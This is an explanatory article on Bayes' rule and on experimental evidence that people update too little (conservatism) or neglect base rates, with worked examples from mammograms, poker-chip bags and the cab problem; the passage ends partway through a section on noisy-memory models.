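# Human limits in probabilistic reasoning and whether machines could do Bayesian updating more reliably

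## What is Bayesian updating, and what counts as doing it well?

Bayesian updating means using Bayes' rule to revise a probability in light of new evidence. The rule combines how probable a hypothesis was before the evidence arrived with how well the hypothesis and its rivals predict that evidence, and gives the probability the hypothesis should have afterwards. Doctors can use it to interpret test results and statisticians to fit models, and many philosophers treat it as the norm for changing one's mind. Psychologists have compared people's judgments with the rule since the 1960s and found that people often depart from it, which raises the question of whether a machine could follow it more reliably. The answer depends on what counts as updating well, which can mean several things.

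### A positive mammogram

The usual illustration is a screening test. This version comes from *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995), which adapted it from earlier work by David Eddy. Of women aged forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. Mammograms are positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and 9.6% of those who do not. If a woman from this group tests positive, how probable is it that she has cancer?

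The 1% is a base rate, meaning how common something is in the relevant population. Before the test, her doctor knows only that she belongs to that population, so 1% is also the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence in question. If she had come in because she felt a lump, she would not be a random draw from the women who attend screening, and her prior should be higher than the 1% base rate. The 80% and the 9.6% are likelihoods, the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The doctor wants to know the posterior, the probability of cancer given the test result.

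Write H for "she has cancer", E for "the test is positive", and P(H|E) for the probability of H given E. Bayes' rule is then:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not H) × P(E|not H)]

The top line is the probability that a woman has cancer and tests positive, 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The bottom line adds the probability that she is healthy and tests positive anyway, 0.99 × 0.096 = 0.09504, which makes 0.10304 in all. Dividing 0.008 by 0.10304 gives about 0.078, or 7.8%. (In Eddy's report, 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%.)

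The same calculation can be done with counts of people instead of probabilities. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and eight of those test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, about 95 also test positive. So eight of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people solve the problem more often in this form. It also makes it easier to see what an update is. The positive result rules out the 897 women who tested negative and leaves the proportions among the other 103 unchanged. The posterior is the share of those 103 who have cancer.

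The low answer surprises people partly because the likelihood, P(E|H), looks like the posterior, P(H|E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example in which the two differ widely. About 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8% of Americans in that age group died that year. The difference is obvious there, but people easily misread "80% of women with cancer test positive" as "80% of women who test positive have cancer".

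### Odds, and a second test

For repeated updates another form of the rule is handier. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. In odds form Bayes' rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under its rival. For a positive mammogram it is 0.80 / 0.096, or about 8.3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/99 by 8.3 gives odds of roughly 1 to 12, which is again a probability of 7.8%. This form separates how plausible the hypothesis already was from how strong the evidence is, two things that are easy to confuse. A likelihood ratio of 8.3 is fairly strong evidence, but cancer remains unlikely because the prior odds were so low. The update depends only on the ratio, not on the size of each likelihood. A test that caught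 8% of cancers and raised a false alarm for 0.96% of healthy women would miss 92% of cancers, yet a positive result from it would be equally strong evidence.

Now suppose the woman also tests positive on a second, different test, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The posterior from the mammogram becomes the prior for the second test, and the odds rise from about 0.084 to about 1.5, a probability of 60%. If she had taken the tests in the reverse order, the first result would have raised the probability from 1% to about 15%, and the mammogram would then have raised it to the same 60%. The order doesn't matter because multiplying the likelihood ratios in either order gives the same product. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* takes logarithms, so that each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to a running total. In base 10 the sum here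 is −2.00 + 0.92 + 1.26 = 0.18, which converts back to odds of 1.5. If the second test had been negative, its likelihood ratio would have been 0.10 / 0.95, and the probability would have ended at 0.9%, slightly below the initial 1%.

This gives a useful check on any reasoner, human or otherwise. If the same evidence in two different orders leads to two different final answers, at least one of them violates the rule, and an observer can see this without knowing the right prior. (The exception is a case where the order is itself informative, say because doctors order the second test only for patients who worry them.)

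Multiplying the two ratios assumed that the tests are independent among women with cancer and among healthy women. Within each group, a positive result on one test must not change the probability of a positive result on the other. Suppose the second test is only another reading of the same film, by someone who always agrees with the first reader. It adds no information, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of cancer should stay at 7.8%. Multiplying by 8.3 again would wrongly raise it to 41%. Bayes' rule still works with dependent evidence, but the likelihoods for the second item have to take the first into account.

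Evidence can also be uncertain. If the film is blurred and the radiologist is only 70% sure that it shows a positive result, the ordinary rule doesn't apply, because it requires certainty about E. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed averaging the probabilities of cancer given each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The probability is 7.8% given a positive result and about 0.2% given a negative one, so the updated probability is 0.7 × 7.8% + 0.3 × 0.2%, or roughly 5.5%. When the radiologist is certain of the result, Jeffrey's formula reduces to the ordinary rule.

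### Four standards

In *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, Brase and Hill (2015) distinguish a narrow sense of Bayesian reasoning, the explicit use of Bayes' theorem, from a broader one, in which a person's estimates change as the theorem requires, whatever mental process produces them. The broader sense is the sensible one for comparing people with machines, since the two are unlikely to reach their estimates by the same process. Updating as the theorem requires is only one of four standards people have in mind when they call someone's probabilities good.

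Probabilities are coherent when they are consistent with one another. None may be negative, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case must add up to 1. A doctor who gives our patient a 75% chance of having cancer and a 30% chance of not having it is incoherent. Lowering the 30% to 25% would make her probabilities coherent, but the 75% would still be almost ten times too high given the numbers she had.

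Most experiments with problems like the mammogram one print the prior and the likelihoods on the page, so they test whether people update correctly from given numbers. Someone who gets the answer wrong has failed at that task. This standard doesn't depend on where the numbers came from. A doctor who believes that 10% of screened women have cancer, when the true figure is 1%, meets it if she correctly calculates a posterior of 48% after a positive mammogram. Yet only about eight of every hundred women to whom she gives that figure will have cancer.

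Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the example of a forecaster who is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% happen. A person can be well calibrated without using all the available evidence. If 1% of women at screening have breast cancer, a doctor who never looks at the mammograms and tells every woman that her chance of cancer is 1% is perfectly calibrated, though she has learned nothing from the test. Her failure appears only when someone looks separately at the women who tested positive, because more than 1% of them have cancer.

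Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated, and he thought the result damaging to the theory of coherence. The result is troubling because the expectation can be wrong, as it is for the colleague with the 10% prior. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows when a coherent forecaster has this expectation. She always has it if she learns the outcome of every earlier event before judging the next. Without that feedback, and for events she treats as interchangeable, she expects calibration only if she also regards the events as independent of one another. In either case, only a comparison of her forecasts with the outcomes can show whether she is calibrated.

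The last standard is closeness to the truth. Suppose the patient is one of the eight who are ill. The doctor who said 7.8% reasoned correctly but was further from the truth than the doctor who said 75%. This can happen in any single case, so one patient is too few to judge a method by. Over all 103 women with positive results, 7.8% is the more accurate answer. A common measure of inaccuracy, which underlies the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if she is not. The average penalty is about 0.07 for saying 7.8% each time and about 0.52 for saying 75%.

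### Why this rule and not another

Bayes' rule follows in a couple of lines from the definition of P(H|E) as the probability of H and E together divided by the probability of E. Its use as a norm for belief, however, needs defending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides that norm into two requirements. First, a person's probabilities at any one time ought to be coherent. Second, when she learns E and nothing else, her new probability for H ought to equal her old probability for H given E. Philosophers call the second requirement conditionalization.

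The best-known argument for coherence concerns betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, and regards a bet as fair when its price matches her probability. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she spends $1.10 to get back $1 and loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If her two probabilities had added up to 0.9, a bookmaker could have bought both tickets from her for 90 cents and collected $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, anyone whose prices break the rules of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book, and John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently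 proved in 1955 that, with suitable limits on the bets allowed, anyone whose prices are coherent is not.

That covers probabilities at a single time. A longer version, due to David Lewis and Paul Teller, covers updating, and Talbott (2001) works it through in a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A woman gives E a probability of 1/5, and H a probability of 1/2 if E is true, but she plans to move to 0.6 if she learns E. A bookmaker who knows her plan proceeds in three steps:

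1. He sells her, for 2 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if E is true.
2. He buys from her, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if H is true, with the money returned if E turns out false.
3. If E turns out true, he sells her a $1 bet on H for 60 cents.

She thinks each price is fair when she accepts it. If E is false, she loses 2 cents on the first bet and the rest is void. If E is true, she gains 8 cents on the first bet but loses 10 cents on the two bets on H, because she sold at 50 and bought at 60, so she still loses 2 cents overall.

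Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. People can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker able to exploit them. Alan Hájek has pointed out that incoherent prices can also guarantee their owner a gain if the other party takes the wrong side, though he repairs the argument by letting people accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. A harder case is someone who has no idea whether a complicated statement is a logical truth, and so may sensibly give it a probability of 0.5. If it is one, she is open to a sure loss, and under the strict theory she is at fault for not having finished the mathematics. Some critics also object that losing money is the wrong kind of reason for calling a belief irrational.

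The accuracy argument doesn't involve money, so it avoids that last complaint. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved that, before the evidence is in, a person should expect, given their own prior, to end up closer to the truth by conditionalizing than by following any other plan. Their proof covers squared error and a wide class of similar measures. In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) removed the dependence on the person's own expectations. They showed that if someone doesn't plan to conditionalize on their prior, some other pair of prior and plan is more accurate in total however the world turns out.

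These theorems are about plans to conditionalize. Concluding that one should actually conditionalize when the evidence arrives requires a further premise, roughly that one should stick to a plan when nothing unforeseen has happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the standard versions also assume that the evidence is a proposition learned with certainty, that the proposition is true, and that it comes from a set of alternatives the person could have specified beforehand.

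Neither the betting argument nor the accuracy argument determines which prior to start from. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians want further constraints, such as spreading probability evenly where there is no reason to favour one possibility. In the mammogram problem the base rate supplies the prior, but many questions have no obvious population from which to take a base rate. Both arguments also assume that someone has already listed the hypotheses. The list for the mammogram problem is complete, since a woman either has cancer or does not. For a question such as why a bridge collapsed, the rule can only divide probability among the listed explanations, and one that nobody has thought of gets none, however well it would have predicted the evidence.

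## How far do people's updates depart from Bayes' rule?

An experimenter can avoid disputes about the prior, and about hypotheses nobody has thought of, by using a game of chance. If a coin toss decides which of two bags to draw from, there are only two hypotheses and each starts at 50%. The psychologist Ward Edwards and his student Larry Phillips began publishing experiments of this kind in 1964 and found that people usually changed their minds too little. A decade later, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky became known for problems in which people seem to change their minds far too much. Both findings have held up fairly well, and they are compatible.

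### Bags of poker chips

One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. What is the probability that this is the mostly red bag?

Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, and each blue chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the other. The four blues cancel four of the eight reds, leaving a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. Since the odds started even, the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is 97%. Most people say 70% or 80%, according to Benjamin's (2018) review, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*. An answer of 70% would be right after a single red chip, and 80% corresponds to about 1.6 red chips.

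In *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards (1968) wrote that people change their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule prescribes, but by too little. He called this error conservatism and estimated, as a first approximation, that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that the error was about the same size whatever the prior, and smaller when each item of evidence was weaker. People in that study came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave their answers as odds on a logarithmic scale.

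The size of the sample affects people less than it should. In a 1972 experiment that Benjamin describes, Kahneman and Tversky used two decks of cards, one with the letter a on two thirds of its cards and the other with it on one third. The rest of the cards carried a b. Different groups judged different samples:

| Sample | Correct probability of the first deck | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a's, 2 b's | 80% | 68% |
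| 8 a's, 4 b's | 94% | 70% |
| 40 a's, 20 b's | 99.9999% | 70% |

These participants apparently relied on the proportion of a's, which is two thirds in every row. Under Bayes' rule, the answer depends on the difference between the counts, which rises from 2 to 20. In other experiments, people paid more attention to sample size. Benjamin pooled the literature and found that the proportion influenced answers about twice as strongly as the sample size, whereas the two have equal weight under Bayes' rule.

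### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires. Kahneman and Tversky (1972) gave the best-known demonstration of it in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, a research bulletin that became a journal article in 1973. They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. Another 86 people heard the same story with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

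Nobody knows exactly how strongly a taste for mathematical puzzles suggests that someone is an engineer, but a description's likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when their odds are compared. The odds given by the group with 70 engineers should be (70/30) / (30/70), or about 5.4, times those given by the group with 30. If people in the group with 30 engineers think Jack is equally likely to be either, people in the other group should put the chance that he is an engineer at 84%. Averaged over the five descriptions, the actual answers were 50% in the group with 30 engineers and 55% in the group with 70.

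The participants understood the base rates. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. One of the five descriptions was deliberately useless. It described a man called Dick as thirty, married, able and well liked by his colleagues. The median answer for him was 50% in both groups, so a useless description led people to drop a base rate that they used correctly when they had no description.

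In a companion study, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of Tom W., a tidy-minded student with a mechanical writing style and a liking for corny puns, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, a field that a separate group had estimated to have almost three times as many students. The rankings correlated at 0.97 with another group's judgments of how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each field, and at −0.65 with the estimated base rates. The sketch came from projective personality tests, and the students who ranked the fields thought that predictions from such tests would pick the right field only 23% of the time.

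Researchers have repeated the Jack experiment many times, often finding that people give the base rate some weight, though less than they should. The result for Dick has been less consistent. Benjamin cites two later experiments that reproduced it and four in which people who read a useless description kept to the base rate. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, obtained both outcomes by changing how they ran the task. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, approved a plan by Chan and Feldman for a larger test that may help, rerunning seven studies from the 1973 article with a target of 800 participants. One reviewer of the plan thought the intervening literature justified some doubt about how the studies would turn out.

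The cab problem, also by Kahneman and Tversky, states every number, whereas descriptions of people leave the strength of the evidence vague. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. Tests show that in such conditions the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The prior odds for Green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so the probability that the cab was Green is 41%. Benjamin reports that when Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high-school graduates, about 10% came near that figure. The most common answer, given by 36%, was 80%. Other researchers have found the same pattern with 99% Blue cabs, where the correct answer drops to about 4%, and a representative survey of 988 people in Germany also found widespread base-rate neglect.

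### One equation for both errors

People stop short with the chips and overshoot with the cabs. A single equation can describe both:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

When a and b both equal 1, the equation is the logarithm of Bayes' rule in odds form. Someone whose b is below 1 treats the evidence as weaker than it is, while an a below 1 means treating the prior as closer to 50% than it is.

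In Edwards's bag problem the prior odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and a has no effect. Any error must come from b, and an answer of 70% implies that b is 0.25. In the cab problem, the popular answer of 80% fits a = 0 and b = 1, which means the person has taken the witness at face value and ignored the proportion of cabs. But both weights can be too low at once. A person with a = 0.6 and b = 0.7 would answer 48% to the cab problem, which is too high, and 91% to the bag problem, which is too low. The cab answer is too high because underweighting the base rate raises it more than underweighting the witness lowers it.

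The economist David Grether introduced the equation in a 1980 experiment, partly to see whether Kahneman and Tversky's findings would hold when people had experience with the task and money at stake. His participants saw six draws from one of two sources and guessed which source it was. Each draw had a two-thirds chance of being an a in the first source and a one-half chance in the second. The prior probability of the first source was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. Suppose it is 1/3 and four of the six draws are a's. The sample matches the first source's proportions exactly, but the likelihood ratio in that source's favor is only 1.4, so the second source is still the better guess, at 59%. Grether found that when a sample's proportions matched a source's, participants favored that source more than the prior and the likelihood ratio could explain. His 1992 follow-up gave equivocal results on this point,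 and Benjamin found little sign of the effect across the literature.

Participants in the 1980 experiment made guesses instead of stating probabilities, so it doesn't give values of a and b that can be compared with others. Benjamin's review gives comparable values, mostly from experiments with chips, balls or cards. He pooled 16 papers for evidence that arrives all at once and drew on eight for evidence that arrives piece by piece.

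| Type of experiment | Weight on the prior (a) | Weight on the evidence (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence all at once | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Evidence all at once, with pay for accuracy | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Evidence one piece at a time | 0.88 | 0.53 |

These are large departures. A person with b at 0.20 would answer 66% to Edwards's problem, and one with b at 0.38 would answer about 78%, close to the answers he reported. In experiments that paid for accuracy, people gave more weight to the evidence but less to the prior, so payment did not eliminate the errors. However, the estimates vary too much for these averages to be treated as constants of human nature. In the piece-by-piece experiments, b ranged from 0.25 to 1.23 and a from 0.51 to 1.88. Of the experiments with chips and the like that varied the prior, people gave it too little weight in five and too much in two. The estimate of b also depends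 heavily on the sample size. It averages 0.70 after a single draw, or 0.86 where the experimenters paid for accuracy, and it fell as the sample grew in every paper that varied only the sample size in one-shot problems.

When a is below 1, evidence for a hypothesis can make people less confident in it. Dale Griffin and Tversky gave people a prior of 90% for one hypothesis and then a sample of ten draws. Under the favoured hypothesis, 60% of draws were expected to be of one type, compared with 40% under its rival. Five draws of that type are neutral evidence and should leave the probability at 90%, but the median answer was 60%. Seven should raise it to 98%, but the median answer was 85%. In another experiment that Benjamin recounts, Troutman and Shanteau drew beads from one of two boxes, and after two draws participants gave one box a probability of 69.9%. The experimenters then presented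 a sample containing no beads and asked for an updated probability, which fell to 66.9%. Just being asked to update seems to have made people less confident in what they already believed.

### Weak evidence and the order of evidence

Most of the early experiments used fairly strong evidence, but people don't underreact to all evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave people signals of varying accuracy and found that they overreact to weak ones and underreact to strong ones, switching at an accuracy of about 64%, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Their fitted curve raises the logarithm of the true likelihood ratio to the power 0.76 and multiplies the result by 0.88. On this curve, starting from a prior of 50%, a signal that is right 55% of the time moves someone to between 56% and 57% instead of the correct 55%.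 A signal that is right 90% of the time moves them only to 83%.

Griffin and Tversky had found the same reversal earlier. People updated much less than Bayes' rule prescribes when two hypotheses made very different predictions, and slightly more than it prescribes when the predictions were similar. The mistake also affects decisions. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy signals, the participants bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

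The curve also helps explain the results with Edwards's bags. One chip from them is a signal with 70% accuracy, and the curve puts the typical response to it at 68% or 69%, which is almost correct. So most of the shortfall after twelve chips must arise when people combine the evidence from several chips, as Edwards suspected.

The order of the evidence also causes errors. It doesn't matter under Bayes' rule, but it does for someone whose a is below 1, because they use the previous posterior as the prior for each new chip and underweight it again. At Benjamin's average of 0.88, a chip from seven draws ago counts only about 40% as much as the latest one.

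Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, designed a task to look for this. Participants had to work out which of two boxes was hidden, one with mostly blue beads and the other with mostly green. The split between majority and minority colour was 51 to 49, 60 to 40 or 90 to 10. Participants gave a probability before seeing any beads and again after each of eight beads, and the payment scheme rewarded honest answers. The sequences came in mirror-image pairs, with the majority colour concentrated early in one and late in the other. In two online studies, the first with 151 participants, recent beads influenced the final answer more than early ones. People also reacted more strongly to beads that contradicted their current belief than to beads that supported it, as the equation predicts when a is too low.

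(Several older experiments found that the earliest evidence also counts for more than evidence from the middle of a sequence. Benjamin knew of none designed to detect both effects at once.)

The same discounting limits how sure a person can become. A Bayesian who keeps drawing from the mostly red bag will approach certainty. With a at 0.88 and b at 0.53, a person's belief would instead hover around 80% however many chips they drew, rising after a run of reds and falling after a few blues. Base-rate neglect therefore makes people jump to conclusions after a single surprising piece of evidence but leaves them less sure than they should be after a long series.

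### Differences between people

An average weight of 0.6 on the prior could mean that everyone underweights it equally, or that some people use it fully and others ignore it. *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengård, Juslin and colleagues, 2022) found something close to the second. When the researchers fitted each person's answers separately, participants fell into two distinct groups, one that largely ignored base rates and one that used them almost perfectly. The researchers had objected that most word problems combine a very low base rate with a very accurate test, as the mammogram problem roughly does, and that base-rate neglect might occur only with such numbers. They tested a much wider range and found base-rate neglect there too.

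Something similar may be true of conservatism. Several papers in Benjamin's review looked at individuals and found that between a third and a half of them did not update at all after receiving a signal. One paper attributed the low average weight on the evidence to these people. The others excluded them and found that everyone else still updated too little. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) examines the question using repeated reports from people who judged an AI system as they received feedback on its performance. Many reports did not change after feedback, and those that did followed the feedback much more closely than the pooled average suggested. A low value of b could mean that people ignored the evidence or that they gave it too little weight. These failures call for different remedies, since a person who ignores a piece of evidence may be able to weigh it properly once they attend to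 it.

### Whose prior?

The cab problem directly shows only that people's answers differ from the result of applying Bayes' rule to the stated numbers. Calling this a failure of updating assumes that the participant's prior was 15%, the stated base rate. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, pointed out that this is an odd assumption for advocates of base-rate neglect to make, since they believe people ignore base rates. Typical word problems don't ask for a probability before presenting the evidence, so they can't show how anyone's belief changed. Mandel thought "statistical inference" was a better name than "Bayesian reasoning" for what they test. Jonathan Koehler had already challenged the standard account in a 1996 review, arguing among other things that base-rate neglect is less universal than its reputation suggests.

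The objection is somewhat persuasive for the cab problem. The problem gives the share of the city's cabs that are Green, but the relevant prior is the share of hit-and-run accidents that involve Green cabs, and the two shares would differ if Green drivers were more reckless. Many participants thought the share of cabs was irrelevant, and any who therefore started at 50% would be right to answer 80%. When Kahneman and Tversky reworded the problem to say that 85% of cab *accidents* involve Blue cabs, far fewer people neglected the figure. A prior of 50% is harder to defend when 99% of the cabs are Blue, and harder still in the engineer and lawyer study, where participants showed that they knew the base rate by answering with it when they had no description.

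Differences in setting also confound comparisons of the two errors. Kopp (2025) notes that psychologists have traditionally studied conservatism with abstract urns and base-rate neglect in realistic scenarios. Benjamin's estimates help with this problem because they show both errors in chip-drawing games, where the experimenter sets the prior by a visible random choice and participants have little reason to substitute their own. Winkler and Murphy, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, raised the separate question of whether laboratory conservatism would carry over to more realistic settings at all.

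Some experiments ask for a probability before and after each piece of evidence, so they can use a person's own last answer as the prior. Ashinoff and colleagues used this method, as did the eight papers behind the last row of Benjamin's estimates. In those eight papers, the estimated weight on the prior is 0.88, compared with 0.60 in experiments that presented the evidence all at once. Some apparent base-rate neglect may therefore disappear once experimenters measure the prior, although the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. Even 0.88 could be slightly too low, because random error in people's stated priors can distort the estimate. Two of the papers corrected for this error and got similar results.

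*Fooling Yourself* (2026) applies the same method to uninformative signals. Any change of belief after such a signal is an error, whatever the person's prior was. Some participants went back to 50% each time, as people did with Dick, and a larger share did so in a treatment called Story.

Another way around the objection is to let people learn the numbers from cases. In an experiment that Mandel describes, participants saw 20 patients one after another, with or without a virus and with or without an illness, and then judged the probability of one given the other. Over 28 such problems, they overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones. Learning from cases also allows another error, which Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, calls neglect of a second base rate. Suppose 18 of the 24 patients with a common symptom have a disease, as do 6 of the 8 patients with a rare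 symptom. Both symptoms predict the disease equally well, at 75%, but people tend to judge the common one the better predictor because they have seen it alongside the disease more often. Shavit argues that people can correct properly for how common the disease is but not for how common the symptom is, or the reverse. No experiment has yet tested whether the two failures occur independently.

*Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) gives the most thorough answer to Mandel. The researchers thought that asking people for a single number, even both before and after the evidence, was not enough. Two people may both expect a third of the chips in a bag to be red but have different reasons. She thinks the bag is nearly all one colour, probably blue, while he thinks it holds a moderate mixture. After one red chip, Bayes' rule takes her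 expectation above 70% and his only to 43%. The researchers therefore had participants draw their beliefs as a bar chart, with one bar for each possible proportion of red chips from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the main condition of the first experiment, 107 people drew a chart before seeing any chips, saw four red chips and one blue, and drew another.

About half of the participants (51%) almost completely ignored their first chart when drawing their second, and only 18% gave it close to its full weight. They had drawn the first chart themselves, so the neglect can't be explained by the experimenter imposing a prior. But they knew nothing about the bag, so their first charts may not have meant much to them. In a later experiment, 44% of people who had to come up with their own prior ignored it, compared with 26% of those given a prior of about the same average shape. About half of the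 participants in the first experiment were also conservative, giving the five chips less weight than they deserved. The weight people gave the chips was almost unrelated to the weight they gave their priors (the correlation was 0.04).

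## Why do people make these errors?

Howe and colleagues found almost no tendency for people who showed more base-rate neglect to also show more conservatism, which counts against a single weakness causing both. Psychologists and economists have proposed several causes, most of which explain some of the experiments well and others badly.

### Judging by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky thought that people replace a hard question with an easier one. When asked how probable it is that Jack is an engineer, people judge how much he resembles a typical engineer and give that as their answer. This shortcut, which Kahneman and Tversky called representativeness, ignores the base rate, because the number of engineers in the group doesn't affect how much Jack resembles one. It also explains why people answered 50% for Dick, who resembles both professions equally, and why they gave much the same answer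 for six cards as for sixty, since a sample with two thirds a's looks like the first deck at any size.

The rankings of Tom W.'s possible fields closely matched judgments of resemblance, which is good evidence for this account. The most famous evidence concerns Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and has marched against nuclear power. Kahneman and Tversky asked which was more likely, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but 85% of participants chose it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

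However, people make the same errors when there is nothing for a case to resemble. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) report that people commit the conjunction fallacy when betting on future events, when judging imaginary aliens about whom nobody has a stereotype, and when the question joins two people, such as Bob being a bank teller and Linda being a feminist. Representativeness has similar trouble explaining base-rate neglect in the cab problem, where the evidence is an accuracy figure rather than a description of a person. Bar-Hillel instead proposed that people discount a base rate when it seems less relevant than the other information, as Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) recount in *Base-Rate Neglect*. This fits the finding that people paid more attention to the 85% when it was a share of cab accidents rather than a share of cabs. Most people give the base rate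 some weight, but representativeness doesn't predict how much.

### A discount on old beliefs

In a formal model by Benjamin and colleagues, a person raises the prior probability of each hypothesis to a power α between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the likelihood, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two hypotheses, α is the weight a from the equation for both errors, with b fixed at 1. If α is 0, the person ignores the prior.

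When evidence keeps arriving, the repeated discount makes beliefs follow recent draws and never settle. If α is 0.5, the weights on the chips, counting back from the latest, are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which never add up to more than 2. Someone who drew only red chips from Edwards's bags would therefore never become more than 84% sure of having the mostly red one, which is how sure a Bayesian would be after two red chips. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that a sports fan who reasoned this way would expect a winning streak to continue even if she knew that the team's ability was fixed, because each streak or slump would persuade her that the team was permanently good or bad.

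Discounting the prior makes beliefs move too much while leaving them too uncertain on average. Suppose 5% of people have a disease and a test is right 90% of the time, whether or not a person is ill. After a positive result, someone who ignores the prior puts her chance of having the disease at 90%, when the correct answer is 32%. But 86% of results are negative, and after a negative result she puts her chance at 10%, when the correct answer is below 1%. Her estimate was 5% before the test, so the negative result raised it when it should have lowered it.

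Besides the estimates of a below 1, the model has some support from an experiment in which Krosnick, Li and Lehman repeated the Jack problem and varied the order of information. When they gave the base rate before the description, the average answer was 53% whether engineers made up 30% or 70% of the group. When the description came first, the averages were 39% and 57%. Resemblance alone doesn't predict this effect of order, but the effect makes sense if people discount whatever they heard earlier. Benjamin and colleagues don't consider the experiment a clear test, because people might treat the base rate as their prior in either order.

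The model describes the neglect of priors but doesn't explain why it happens or account for people who give the evidence too little weight. Its predictions also depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose two new employees, Heidi and Tarso, are equally likely to perform better in any month. The chance that Heidi wins all of the first five months is 1 in 32, and once she has won the first it is 1 in 16, about 6%. Someone with an α of 0.5 who updates their belief about the five-month sweep after that first win would put the chance at 27%. They would say 6% if they considered whether Heidi would win the next four months, even though the two questions are now equivalent.

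People do show this sort of inconsistency, which may count in the model's favour. In a study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, participants gave a 22% chance that a car's failure to start had some cause other than the battery, fuel system or engine. When the researchers listed the other causes separately, their total probability rose to 44%. There is less evidence for the assumption that people discount each posterior again at the next step. Benjamin and colleagues know of no direct test, though two experiments found evidence against the main alternative, in which people pool everything they have seen and update once from their original prior.

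### Noisy memories and small samples

Costello and Watts suggest that people do follow probability theory, but with an unreliable memory. To estimate how often it rains, a person counts the rainy days she can recall and divides by the number of days. Each time she consults a memory there is a small chance, d, that she misreads it, taking a dry day for a rainy one or the reverse. If the true proportion is P, her average estimate will be:

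(1 − 2d) × P + d

If the chance of misreading a case, d, is 10%, the average estimate is 14% for an event that happens 5% of the time and 86% for one that happens 95% of the time. The errors don't cancel out, because a rare event leaves many more non-occurrences to misread than occurrences. Random noise therefore shifts estimates systematically toward 50%, which looks like conservatism.

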